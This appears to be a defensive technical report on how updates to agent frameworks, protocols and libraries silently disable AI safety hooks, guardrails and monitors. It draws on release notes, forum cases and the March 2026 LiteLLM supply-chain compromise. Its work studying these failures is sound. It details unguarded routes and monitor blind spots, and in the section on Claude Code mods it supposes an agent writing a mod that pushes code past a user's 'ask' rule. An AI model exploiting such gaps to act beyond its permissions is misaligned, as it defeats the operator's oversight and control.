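# How software updates can silently disable AI agent safety layers

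## How safety layers attach to agent software, and how an update can remove them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model reads a request and chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email. A program called the agent framework (many papers call it a harness) carries out the action, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the job is done. The model acts through tools, which are functions that the framework offers it by name. Models make mistakes, and strangers can plant instructions in the web pages and files that an agent reads, so operators add safety layers, which are software that records, checks or blocks what the agent does.

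A safety layer works only as long as the software around it keeps calling it, passing it data and acting on its decisions, and that surrounding software changes quickly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five open-source coding agents each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. The code editor VSCode and GitHub's command-line tool averaged 0.6 to 0.8 over the same period. The paper also reproduces a session in which one of the agents, Qwen Code, updated itself without the user doing anything.

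An update can leave a safety layer that is still installed and configured but has no effect. The failure is silent if the agent keeps working and no error appears.

### One tool call, from model to tool

An input guardrail checks the text that enters an agent's model, and an output guardrail checks the text that comes out. A guardrail must read the text from the right place. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) describes one that reads a field called `messages`, while a newer kind of request carries the text in a field called `input`. The guardrail then inspects empty or outdated text and finds nothing wrong. Guardrails can also miss some agents in a chain. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in its toolkit run only for the first agent, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. If a developer splits one agent into a chain of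 three, the middle one therefore has neither.

The model now outputs a call to a tool, `delete_file`, with a path as its argument. Before running the tool, the framework reaches a hook, where it calls the operator's own code. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows how many details this step depends on. The operator has to register the code under the event name `PreToolUse`, with that exact capitalization, and supply a pattern that matches the tool's name. If the tool comes from a server called `files`, its full name is `mcp__files__delete_file`. The pattern `mcp__files__.*` matches that name, but `mcp__files` matches nothing. If someone later ships the same server inside a plugin, the name gets a longer prefix and the old pattern no longer matches. The hook receives its input as JSON, a text format made of named fields, and responds with an exit code. Exit code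 2 blocks the action, but exit code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, lets it go ahead by default.

A tool outside the framework needs a client for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call external tools. The client is a natural place to compare a server's tools with an approved list. That comparison becomes outdated if the tools change and the client isn't notified. The specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) specifies only that a server "should" notify subscribed clients when its list changes.

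The operator can route tool or model traffic through a gateway, a separate service between client and server. Gateways depend on the format of the messages they read, and MCP's format changed in July 2026. Under the previous revision, a client opened a session first, and each later request carried the session's ID in a header, `Mcp-Session-Id`. The announcement of the new revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) shows the same tool call in both formats. The new format removes the session and the opening handshake, and each message carries the client's details. Two new headers name the operation and the tool, so a gateway written for the new format can route the call more easily, without opening its body. But a gateway that allowed, for example, ten deletions per session could no longer count them by session.

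Next the server deletes the file, if the operating system lets it. A sandbox is a set of operating-system restrictions on what a program may access. It doesn't depend on message formats, but it does depend on the machine it runs on. Anthropic explains that if a component Claude Code's sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Even a working sandbox wouldn't stop the deletion in our example, because Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands, while MCP servers run directly on the host. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured which agent actions various controls check. They had a related problem with a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried, so they had to keep the test machine on the third.

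Finally, a log reader scans the record of the agent's actions and raises alerts. It depends on events arriving in the same place under the same names. The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated the protocol's own logging feature, which means it still works but developers should stop using it. The revision also changed the error code for a missing resource from -32002 to -32602. An alert that counts -32002 errors will stop firing when the server upgrades.

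### Five ways a change defeats a layer

The simplest failure is that the layer never loads. If Claude Code's settings give the wrong path for a hook's script, the hook doesn't run, and the only sign is a notice in the session transcript, which may go unread when the agent runs unattended. A limit on the number of hooks can also keep a layer from loading. From version 2.1.304, the skills (packaged instructions) from any one source can register at most 1,024 hooks in a session. A skill that exceeds the limit still runs, but without any of its hooks, and the operator has to turn on debug logging to find out.

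A layer can also load properly but never be called. In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that reapplying a plugin or saving an approval rule was enough to let a forbidden edit through while the policy plugin was active. A hook that matches tools by name also stops being called when its tool is renamed.

After an update, the framework may still call the safety layer, but the layer can't read the data it needs because that data has moved to another field of the object it inspects. The problem is worse when a framework keeps two descriptions of one event. The structured record may contain a dangerous tool call while a text field next to it looks harmless, and a layer that reads the text field will approve the call.

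A safety layer can detect a problem correctly and still fail to stop it if the agent software ignores the result. In one case that Liao reproduced in the toolkit NeMo Guardrails, a detector correctly reported a match, but the framework let the output through because nothing connected the detector's result to the decision to block. The same failure occurs when a developer writes a hook to exit with code 1, believing that this blocks the action, but the agent software doesn't treat that code as a block.

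A new route can also let an action bypass a safety layer that still works. A hook that guards Claude Code's file-writing tools doesn't run when the model writes the same file with a shell command. Such routes can appear or disappear between versions. Before version 2.1.314, a hook written for the shell tool, Bash, didn't run on shell commands that the agent started through another tool, Monitor. OpenAI's tool guardrails apply to function tools that a developer defines, so a developer who replaces one of these with a tool that OpenAI hosts can't assume the guardrail will still apply.

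Toyoda and colleagues tried to list every path by which an agent's decision can take effect. They found 15, and the ordinary gateway arrangement checks one of them. Five escape every control placed above the kernel, including background processes that keep running after the tool call that started them ends. The researchers tested only four of the 15 paths in experiments and analyzed the rest without testing them. Still, the analysis gives some reason to worry about updates that add features, because a new feature can move an agent's work from a checked path to an unchecked one without changing the safety layer.

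### Why these failures are quiet

In an ordinary break, an update renames a function that the agent needs, the program crashes on startup, and somebody fixes it that morning because no work can happen until they do.

An agent doesn't need a safety layer to do its work. If it loses its check on deletions, it still deletes files just as well, perhaps slightly faster. Ordinary software tests don't help much in detecting the loss, since they mostly check whether the program does its job. Liao ran functional checks on five cases in which a safety layer had lost its input or its effect, and the checks passed.

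The layer's own output is no better a guide, because a monitor that receives nothing produces the same empty report as a monitor that finds nothing. Suppose a working monitor raises alerts at random times, once every ten weeks on average. The chance that it stays quiet in any given week is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, while a dead monitor is always quiet. An operator who put the chance of a dead monitor at 1% before a quiet week should raise it to about 1.1% afterwards, and to only 2.7% after ten quiet weeks in a row. If the monitor normally raised twenty alerts a week, one quiet week would make it almost certain that the monitor was dead. Silence is therefore least informative for layers that guard against rare actions, which are often the worst ones.

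Developers can configure software to raise an error when an update breaks compatibility. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a client set to that revision alone raises an error instead of connecting to an older server, while a client set to "auto" falls back to the old protocol.

The same choice arises when a check itself breaks. The check fails open if the framework lets the waiting action go ahead, and fails closed if the framework refuses it. Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open, so a command runs even if the guard script is missing. Since version 2.1.295, an operator can make them fail closed by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. OpenAI's Guardrails library, as documented in late 2025, also failed open by default, which the documentation confusingly called "fail-safe" mode. If a guardrail couldn't run, for instance because of an invalid model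 name, the library returned the same value as for clean content.

A decent argument for failing open is that otherwise an outage in one checking service stops every agent that depends on it. But operators can't easily tell whether their guards fail open or block. In Claude Code, if a command hook times out before a tool call, the call continues, whereas a callback hook, written with Anthropic's developer kit, blocks the call if it times out. On Windows, a guard written for the PowerShell command line can block on failure by default, then stop doing so once someone installs Git for Windows, a version-control program.

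Failing closed only helps when the framework detects that a check has failed. A guardrail that inspects an empty field finishes on time and returns a valid answer, so no `onFailure` setting takes effect.

### Versions, ranges, pins and lockfiles

Developers label each release of a program with a version number, such as 2.4.1. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* sets out a widespread convention that calls the three parts major, minor and patch. An update from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 should contain only bug fixes, while an update to 2.5.0 adds features but leaves existing uses working. An update to 3.0.0 contains a breaking change, which makes software that relies on the program stop working as it did before. Anything may change at any time in versions below 1.0.0.

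All this applies to the public interface, the part developers have declared others may rely on. A safety layer often relies on more than that. If it needs plugins to run in a certain undocumented order, a patch release can change that order without breaking any rule. This is a behavioural change, in which names and types stay the same and the code still runs but does something different. Some components don't follow the convention at all. MCP labels its revisions by date, so readers can't tell from the labels that the update from 2025-11-25 to 2026-07-28 contains breaking changes.

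When one package needs another, its developer states which versions are acceptable. A version range allows more than one. In SemVer's example, a program accepts a library from version 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0, so an installer may pick 3.2.0 as soon as it is released. A pin allows exactly one version, such as 3.1.0, but it may not cover transitive dependencies, which are packages installed because another package needs them. If a safety layer needs a networking library that needs a JSON parser, pinning the safety layer may leave the parser free to change. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every installed package, including the parser. It often also records a hash of each package, a fingerprint that changes if the package's contents do.

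Dependency requirements that are too tight cause what SemVer calls "version lock", where upgrading one package means releasing new versions of everything that depends on it. If the requirements are too loose, the developer has assumed compatibility with more future versions than is reasonable, which SemVer calls "version promiscuity".

### Five views on what to do

Some engineers would pin the version of every component so that nothing around a safety layer changes until someone decides it should. Others would update often, in small steps, and test the safety layers against each update before any agent runs on it. Another proposal is for developers of frameworks and protocols to give safety layers stable, versioned interfaces and announce any change to an event name or message format well in advance. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving enforcement outside the framework,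 arguing that today's hooks are optional and share a process with the agent they are meant to restrain. Some engineers would also send each layer known-bad tests, which are harmless actions it must block or report, for as long as the agent runs, and would trust only layers that have recently passed.

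## Recorded cases of agent controls that stopped working unnoticed

Release notes and support forums from 2025 and 2026 record many safety layers that did nothing for a while. Some of these failures were regressions, in which an update broke a working control. Others came from deliberate changes that the vendor announced but an operator could easily miss. The rest were plain bugs or missing coverage, in controls that nobody has shown ever worked. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to update, because staying on an old version avoids a regression but leaves a plain bug in place.

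### One hyphen in Claude Code 2.1.195

Anthropic's notes for Claude Code 2.1.195, released on June 26, 2026, list a fix for hyphenated matchers (the tool-name patterns in a hook's settings). These had been "accidentally substring-matching", and from this version they match exactly.

Suppose an agent searches the web through an MCP server called `brave-search`, and the operator has written a hook that blocks any query containing a customer's name. The hook's matcher is `mcp__brave-search`, and the search tool's full name would be something like `mcp__brave-search__web_search`.

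Before the update, Claude Code looked for the matcher anywhere in the tool's name. The hook ran because the matcher is identical to the first 17 of the name's 29 characters. Anthropic's hooks reference suggests that the matcher's hyphen caused this behavior, since a hyphen still makes Claude Code treat matchers for two event types as regular expressions, search patterns that can match any part of a text. Claude Code now requires this matcher to be identical to the tool's full name, so it skips the hook.

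| Matcher | Compared with `mcp__brave-search__web_search` before 2.1.195 | Since 2.1.195 |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp__brave-search` | Occurs inside the name, so the hook runs | Not identical, so Claude Code skips the hook |
| `mcp__brave-search__.*` | Matches, so the hook runs | Matches, so the hook runs |

The longer matcher works because its last two characters, which match any text, make Claude Code treat it as a regular expression again. The two underscores before them keep it from also matching another server, such as `brave-search-beta`.

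The operator would see nothing unusual. Unless an ordinary permission rule stopped the call, the query would go out with the customer's name in it and the agent would get its search results. The hook would still be in the settings file, and its script would still work if the operator ran it by hand.

Reading the changelog might not have helped much either. The online version (Anthropic, 2026) collapses long lists of bug fixes, so a reader skimming the June 26 entry sees a setting for mouse clicks and improvements to voice mode, but nothing about hooks. Four days after the release, *Major Updates in Claude Code v2.1.194–v2.1.196* (Ishikawa, 2026) did flag hook matching as a change that might affect existing setups.

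The old behavior was worth fixing because hooks can approve calls as well as block them, and a loose match on an approving hook lets through tools that the hook's author never considered. The lost guard in this example is an inference from the release note, not a reported incident. An operator who had always used the longer pattern would not have lost the guard.

### Layers that never loaded

The Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's library for building agents on the same foundation as Claude Code. Earlier versions, called the Claude Code SDK, read settings files from the user's home folder and the project. Version 0.1.0, released in 2025, stopped reading them unless the developer set the `settingSources` option. Anthropic explained at the time that these files can hold hooks and permissions, and that an agent wouldn't find a project's hooks without the option. A developer who kept a guard against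 `rm -rf` in the project's settings file could therefore lose it by upgrading, while the agent still appeared to work normally.

Anthropic announced this change in its Python changelog, which listed "No filesystem settings by default" among the breaking changes. The change was reasonable, because a deployed application shouldn't behave differently due to a file that happens to be on the machine, and one customer's settings shouldn't leak into another's session.

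The announcement was easy to miss, though. In an older copy of the migration guide, Anthropic ended the steps for TypeScript developers with "That's it! No other code changes are required." The changed default appeared further down the same page. A developer's best clue would probably have been the agent ignoring the team's coding conventions, which could happen because the SDK also stopped reading `CLAUDE.md`, the file of project instructions.

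The change didn't affect hooks that developers passed to the SDK in code, because those hooks didn't depend on the files. According to Anthropic's current documentation, managed policy settings, which an administrator imposes, are also unaffected and load whatever the option's value.

Anthropic later restored the old default. Its current guide describes the change as brief and tells developers that they don't need to do anything. The change may not have been that brief, since the older guide described the no-settings default while telling developers to install version 0.2.0 or a compatible later one, though that guide could also have been out of date. Restoring the default creates the opposite problem for an application that had come to rely on isolation, because it now reads whatever settings files it finds. Passing an empty list is supposed to prevent that, but versions of the Python SDK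 up to 0.1.59 treated an empty list as an omitted option.

Administrators' policies have also failed to load. Until June 8, 2026, a bug made Claude Code drop all of an organization's remotely managed settings, without an error, if one entry was invalid. A typo in a minor setting could therefore remove every restriction in those settings. Anthropic then changed Claude Code to apply the valid entries and report the invalid one. In November, Anthropic also added a notice to its desktop app for sessions in which the organization's remote settings haven't loaded.

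A new version can disable a guard even on machines that haven't updated. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic added a shorter setting to stop Claude Code from crediting itself in commits, `"attribution": false`. Older versions skip any settings file that contains it. If someone makes this cosmetic edit to a project's shared settings file, a colleague's older copy of Claude Code will ignore the whole file, including any hooks in it. Anthropic warned about this in the changelog and advised teams to keep the longer form in shared files, but the colleague who needs the warning hasn't updated and so has the least reason to read it.

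### Guards the software never called

An operator can add a file-path condition to a hook so that it runs only when the agent touches certain files. In the notes for Claude Code 2.1.176, from June 12, 2026, Anthropic reported fixing these conditions so that documented patterns "now match correctly". The examples included `Read(~/.ssh/**)` and `Read(.env)`, which cover places where private keys and passwords are usually stored. An operator who had copied one of these patterns may have had a hook that never ran on the files it was meant to guard. The notes don't identify the version that introduced the bug.

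About five weeks later, version 2.1.214 changed what some of these conditions mean. Classmethod (2026) counted 47 changes in that release and listed this as one of two breaking changes. A hook condition such as `Edit(src/**)` now covers only the `src` folder directly inside the working directory, whereas it previously also covered `src` folders deeper in the project. In a repository with code in `packages/api/src`, edits to that code would no longer trigger the hook protecting it. The operator has to write `Edit(**/src/**)` to restore the old coverage.

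There was a good reason for this announced change. In an allow rule, the same pattern had been approving writes to any folder named `src` in the directory tree. A narrower reading of the pattern makes an allow rule safer but a guard weaker, so a vendor that applies the same reading to both will expose some users whichever reading it chooses.

Claude Code has also failed to apply bans on tools. It can start subagents, which are agents that take on part of a job, and an operator can list the tools that a subagent may not use. According to Anthropic's *v2.1.178*, from June 15, 2026, entries that banned a whole MCP server had been "silently ignored". An operator who barred a research subagent from the company's database server this way would have had a configuration that looked valid, but the subagent could still have queried the database. This was a bug, and updating fixes it.

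LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to many companies' models. Operators could attach a guardrail to a particular model to check its replies. Until March 18, 2026, that guardrail ran when the gateway streamed a reply, sending it piece by piece as the model produced it, but didn't run when a program asked for the whole reply at once.

In *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*, michelligabriele (2026) attributes the failure to a missing function call. LiteLLM decides whether to run a guardrail by checking for its name in the request's metadata. On the streaming path, a function first copied the names of the model's guardrails into that metadata. The non-streaming path didn't call that function, so LiteLLM didn't find the names and skipped the guardrails.

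The operator would have seen the guardrail in the configuration and replies arriving as usual, though they were unchecked. A quick test could easily have passed because the guardrail ran on streamed replies and on requests that named it explicitly. The fix took five lines of code and ten tests. An earlier repair to the same feature had covered only the checks that run before the model is called. The record contains no evidence that whole replies were ever checked, so this is missing coverage rather than a regression.

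Anthropic's own gateway for Claude Code has a similar gap. Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models, can apply a guardrail named in a request's header, but the gateway doesn't forward that header. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic added a warning that appears at start-up if the gateway's managed settings name a guardrail through that header and none of its Bedrock connections sets one.

There is less evidence for Antigravity, Google's coding agent, which comes as an editor, a desktop app and a command-line tool. In August 2026, Ryujin reported in *Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks* that a hook meant to block the installation of one software package had no effect in the editor, and the agent installed the package every time.

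Another user in the thread then ran a controlled test with a hook written to log and allow each call. The user set it to match every tool and registered it in three documented places. The command-line tool (version 1.1.10) ran the hook on every tool call, but the editor (2.1.1) and the desktop app (2.5.0) never ran it and gave no error. All three products used the same registration, so a mistake in the script can't explain the difference.

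Google didn't confirm the finding in the thread. The tester pointed to a July blog post that showed hook data apparently captured in the editor, so hooks may work in some build. The apps' bundled documentation describes hooks for all three products, so a reader would expect protection in each. Until Google clarifies, this looks like missing coverage, and the only workaround in the thread is to use the command-line tool.

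### Guards that couldn't read their input

In August 2026 a Windows user of Cursor, another coding agent, set up a hook to keep it out of the folder where Claude Code stores its files. The user also turned on Cursor's fail-closed setting. Cursor's command-line tool, version 2026.08.11, read the files anyway. The hook's script denied access when the user ran it by hand with a realistic input, so the user concluded that Cursor never started the hook.

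A member of Cursor's staff explained in the forum thread *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* that Cursor had in fact started the hook. On Windows, however, it put a byte-order mark, an invisible character that marks a text's encoding, in front of the JSON. A standard JSON parser rejects such input, and the script's error handler responded to the failure by allowing the action.

The user's fail-closed setting had no effect because the script caught its own error and returned a valid "allow". Testing by hand missed the problem because the test input lacked the invisible character, so it checked the script but not the connection between Cursor and the script. The workaround is one line that strips the character before parsing, and the user confirmed that the guard then worked. Staff described the problem as a known issue and gave no date for a proper fix. They advised the same workaround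 for hooks that Cursor imports from Claude Code. The problem counts as a bug rather than a regression, since nobody in the thread identified an earlier version that worked.

A monitor can also miss events because a tool's name has changed. In the Claude Agent SDK, the tool that starts subagents was named `Task` in certain events until a release changed the name to `Agent`. Anthropic called this "an unintentional breaking change in a patch release", restored `Task` in the update after 0.2.68, and announced that the new name would come with the next minor release. While the change was in place, a monitor that counted `Task` events would have reported no subagents, however many the agent started.

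A vendor can deliberately remove a log event that alerts depend on. On October 21, 2026, Anthropic added a telemetry event, `safety_event`, to Claude Code for every tool call that a permission rule, hook, sandbox or other check had stopped, sent back or turned into a prompt. The event would have been an obvious basis for an alert. Six days later, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop sending it. Any alert built on it in those six days would stop firing after the next update.

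Vendors can do better by warning operators, as Anthropic did with another change to telemetry. Since September 24, Claude Code has ignored variables in a project's settings files that turn on telemetry export. A team that exported its logs this way would stop receiving them after updating. In the same release, Anthropic added a startup notice that lists the ignored variables, so the operator finds out that day that the export has stopped.

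### Decisions that had no effect

A Cursor hook can return "allow", "deny" or "ask", and "ask" should pause the agent until the user decides. In the forum thread *Hooks*, Cursor's staff replied to a report about version 2.4.21 and confirmed that "ask" had broken somewhere between versions 2.2 and 2.3. For shell commands and calls to MCP tools, the hook ran and returned "ask", but no prompt appeared and the agent continued.

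This is the clearest regression among the Cursor cases, because staff linked it to a range of versions. It's also harder to spot than a broken "deny" would be, because a user who has asked to approve risky commands and sees no prompt can reasonably assume the agent hasn't tried any. Staff suggested using "deny" for critical operations until a fix arrived, which blocks them without giving the user a chance to approve them.

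When a tool call in Claude Code needs permission, a hook can respond on the user's behalf. One type of hook starts a second agent to investigate before responding. In the changelog for September 22, 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that such an agent's answer "could never allow or deny the request". An operator could have paid for an investigation of every request and had every result discarded. Whether this was a bug or an unfinished feature, the remedy was to make the failure visible, and Claude Code now shows an error that points to the types of hook that work.

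A hook may also return the wrong answer. Some Claude Code hooks consist of a prompt that a model evaluates. Until October 8, 2026, a bug meant that a hook phrased as an instruction, such as "Block commands that…", could allow what it was supposed to block. The framework still called the hook, the model read the input, and the framework applied the verdict, so an operator would have found the bug only by trying a forbidden command.

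### Routes around a working guard

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced mods, plugins that can run tools themselves and change Claude Code's behavior more deeply than ordinary plugins can. On November 9, it announced that tool calls made by mods would no longer trigger a permission prompt, even under a user's own "ask" rules. Rules that deny an action and an organization's policy still apply.

Two other announced changes make this one more significant. Since September 28, terminal and VSCode sessions have started in auto mode by default. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. On November 9, the same day as the change to prompts, mods that Claude writes began turning on in auto mode without user confirmation.

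A user with default settings might have a rule that Claude Code must ask before it runs `git push`. The agent could write a mod that turns on without the user's approval and pushes code without triggering the prompt. The user would notice only that the prompt didn't appear. This is an inference from three lines of a changelog, and auto mode's classifier might still block one of the steps. Changing the "ask" rule to a "deny" rule prevents the unprompted push, but it also blocks pushes that the user would have approved.

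That autumn, Anthropic twice changed the starting permission mode for non-interactive sessions of Claude Code and the Python Agent SDK that ran through another company's cloud or with telemetry off. On September 29, it made these sessions start in auto mode if no permission mode was configured, and on October 16 it changed them back to the default mode. A scheduled job could therefore have had its method of approving actions replaced twice in 17 days without anyone editing its settings. An operator who had set the mode explicitly would have avoided both changes.

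On October 20 Anthropic also stopped applying administrators' lists of approved MCP servers to certain local servers that the organization had defined in a separate managed file. Anthropic wrote of these servers that "one your allowlist left out now loads on upgrade". Administrators who want to block such a server now have to add it to a deny list.

Two gaps involved subagents. Until June 15, the auto mode classifier did not cover the launch of subagents, so a subagent could request a blocked action without review. A week later, Anthropic's v2.1.186 fixed a bug in which deny rules failed to stop Claude Code from starting a forbidden type of subagent if it gave the subagent a name.

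In the June 2026 forum thread *Unstable Cursor Hooks*, Cursor staff acknowledged cases in which the hook meant to run before a tool call doesn't run for specific tools, including the built-in web search. An operator who wants to inspect everything an agent sends to the web can't rely on that hook alone.

### The limits of these records

None of these sources gives a rate of unnoticed failures. A release note doesn't show how many operators had a hyphen in a matcher, or how many of those had no other check in place.

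It is also rarely clear from notes about fixes when a fault began, so it is hard to attribute the faults to updates. Only two of the cases, Cursor's broken "ask" and the SDK's renamed tool, are clear regressions by the vendor's own account. Anthropic announced the hyphen change and the SDK's new default in its notes, though both would feel like regressions to anyone who relied on the old behavior. In most of the other cases, the control might have been useless from the day it shipped.

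Reports of harm are scarce. The Cursor user's agent read files it shouldn't have, and Ryujin's agent installed a package that the hook should have blocked. Both users found out because they were checking. An operator who wasn't checking would have had nothing to report, so the scarcity of reports is only weak evidence that little went wrong.

Users can also report that a control has failed when it hasn't. In the thread *Unstable Cursor Hooks*, a user wrote that hooks stopped working from one version of Cursor to the next, and listed several as not working in 3.7.19 after asking a model to test them. Cursor's staff replied that a model can't see whether a hook has run, so its answer is a guess, and that only the hook log is reliable. They added that a hook for starting subagents won't run if the agent starts none. The user may still have been right about some of the hooks, but the thread doesn't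 settle this.

More of these cases come from Claude Code than from any other product, mostly because Anthropic publishes so much. Its changelog dates hundreds of small changes, including embarrassing ones. According to the user who tested Antigravity, every hook-related fix in Google's public changelog concerned the command-line tool. A vendor that never documents its hook failures will look better in a survey like this than one that fixes and describes them. Even Anthropic's changelog sometimes lacks detail, and its entire entry for October 18, 2026 is "Bug fixes and reliability improvements".

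## The case for freezing versions

An operator who can't tell from a changelog whether an update affects a safety layer can decline the update. Engineers who recommend this argue that when a hook blocks a forbidden deletion in a test, the result is direct evidence only for the tested versions of the framework, the MCP client and every library beneath them. If any of these is updated, the hook probably still works, but the operator no longer has direct evidence that it does. They conclude that the operator should run exactly the set of components that passed, and change it only on purpose, after testing the new set.

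Frequent releases strengthen the case for freezing versions. An operator who took every release of the fastest-changing coding agent counted by Ben Sghaier and colleagues would have to repeat the tests two or three times a day. With a frozen set of versions, the operator can test once a month, on a day when someone is free to investigate a failure.

Freezing would have prevented some of the recorded failures. A hook with the matcher `mcp__brave-search` would still run in Claude Code 2.1.194, the version before the hyphen change. Workarounds for a frozen version's bugs also keep working, though the operator has to find the bugs first.

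### How to freeze an agent's software

The operator first turns off automatic updates, because pinning a version doesn't stop a program from updating itself, as Qwen Code did. The operator then replaces version ranges with exact pins, for example `litellm==1.82.6` instead of `litellm>=1.82`. Finally, a tool such as uv, a Python package installer, generates a lockfile that records the exact version of every dependency, including transitive ones, and every machine installs from that file.

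The lockfile should include hashes, so the installer can refuse a file that an attacker has swapped in under the same version number. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python packages, warns in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't create a proper lockfile, because it records versions without hashes.

A lockfile for Python packages usually leaves out the system libraries beneath them. Operators can freeze these too by building a container image, which bundles a program with the files it needs to run. Images have readable tags such as `1.82.3-stable`, but a publisher can move a tag to a different image. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so it identifies only one image. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists two images, tagged `1.82.3` and `1.82.3-stable`, that match the same source commit but have different digests.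 An image doesn't include the host machine's kernel, so a kernel-level control like the one Toyoda and colleagues tried also needs a frozen host.

An operator who wants newer versions can set a waiting period, which makes the installer ignore releases younger than a chosen age and gives other people time to find malware in them. In uv, `exclude-newer = "P3D"` sets the wait to three days, and PyPI announced an equivalent for pip, the standard installer, from version 26.1. The operator generates a new lockfile under this rule, compares it with the old one, runs the safety layer's tests and deploys the new versions if the tests pass.

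### Why pinning direct dependencies isn't enough

Bob (2026), an AI agent with a blog, describes a real chain of three packages in *The PyPI Attack That Missed Me*. Bob's workspace depends on dspy, a library for building programs around language models, and dspy depends on LiteLLM, which is both a library and a gateway. The workspace's lockfile held dspy at 3.0.4 and LiteLLM at 1.80.0.

Suppose the workspace had pinned only dspy, and dspy accepted any recent version of LiteLLM. The installer would then pick the newest LiteLLM whenever someone built the environment from scratch. On March 24, 2026, the newest version went from clean to malicious within half an hour.

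| What the workspace fixes | dspy | LiteLLM installed at 10:30 UTC | LiteLLM installed at 11:00 UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Newest | 1.82.6 | 1.82.8 (malicious) |
| dspy only | 3.0.4 | 1.82.6 | 1.82.8 (malicious) |
| Everything, by lockfile | 3.0.4 | 1.80.0 | 1.80.0 |

The pin on dspy works as intended but has no effect on LiteLLM. The workspace could also pin LiteLLM directly, but LiteLLM has its own dependencies, and Bob's lockfile contains hundreds of packages.

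### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

An attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC that day and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the break-in started with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build system. According to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, the build system ran Trivy without a pinned version, so a malicious release of the scanner could steal the credentials for publishing on PyPI. The malicious LiteLLM releases then spread through installs that were also unpinned.

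The malware in version 1.82.7 was in the gateway's code and ran when a program imported that part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python executes files of this type whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if no program used LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, it also tried to install a backdoor on every machine in the cluster. OSV's official advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), adds that the malware disguised a background service as "System Telemetry Service" and recommends replacing any credentials the malware could have reached.

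FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, found the malware when a plugin connecting Cursor to tools over MCP pulled in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The plugin's user hadn't asked for this version of LiteLLM. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which is how an engineer noticed it.

Many other people were exposed in the same way. In a follow-up, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency and found that 2,054 (88%) had version rules that allowed the malicious versions. Most of these rules set only a minimum version. The count excludes packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly. Users of LiteLLM's official gateway image were safe because the company had pinned the image's dependencies.

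Accounts differ on how long the malware was available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between the first upload and its quarantine of the package. PyPI's timing is probably the most reliable, because it carried out the quarantine and recorded the first malware report 79 minutes after the upload, when both shorter periods would already have ended. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the company had worked with PyPI to delete the files by 16:00 UTC.

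PyPI estimates from its download figures that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs at the time were unpinned and fetched the newest version. A three-day waiting period would have protected them, since the malicious versions were available for only about two and a half hours. But waiting works best when other users install new releases sooner and discover any malware. If FutureSearch's plugin had ignored new releases for three days, its engineer wouldn't have found the malware that morning. Security researchers also regularly scan PyPI's packages, so detection doesn't depend solely on such accidents. Some malware, however, stays available longer than any practical waiting period. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that reporting and removing a malicious package takes 209 days on average.

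A short wait before updating is also less useful against an update that quietly disables a guard, because scanners look for malware, not changes in how hooks match names. Ishikawa's article about the hyphen change appeared four days after the release, so an operator with a three-day wait would have accepted the update a day earlier.

These accounts describe theft, and none mentions the malware switching off a guardrail. The compromise still matters for safety layers because unpinned installs bring in a vendor's well-meant changes to hook behavior the same way. An attacker whose code runs inside a gateway could presumably interfere with its checks too.

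### A guardrail fix six days earlier

Less than a week before the attack, LiteLLM had given its users a good reason to upgrade. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated March 18, describes a leak through custom guardrails, which are checks that operators write themselves for the gateway. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of just its verdict, LiteLLM could copy the request's headers, which could include plain-text API keys, into its spending logs and monitoring traces. The guardrail still worked, but anyone who could read the logs could take the keys.

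LiteLLM told users to upgrade to "1.82.3+". An operator could follow this advice by writing `litellm>=1.82.3`, which removes the leak. But if the operator's build system rebuilt the gateway from PyPI at 11:00 UTC on March 24, the same rule would install 1.82.8, and the attacker would get the keys anyway.

An operator with a frozen deployment should first have checked whether any custom guardrail returned the full request. If none did, the leak didn't apply and the upgrade could wait for the next planned update. If one did, the operator should have moved to exactly 1.82.3, recorded its hash, rerun the guardrail tests and stayed on that version. LiteLLM later audited versions 1.82.3 to 1.82.6 and found all four clean. The operator also had to replace any keys already in the logs, since upgrading wouldn't do that. Rewriting the guardrail to return only its verdict would probably have stopped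 the leak without a new version.

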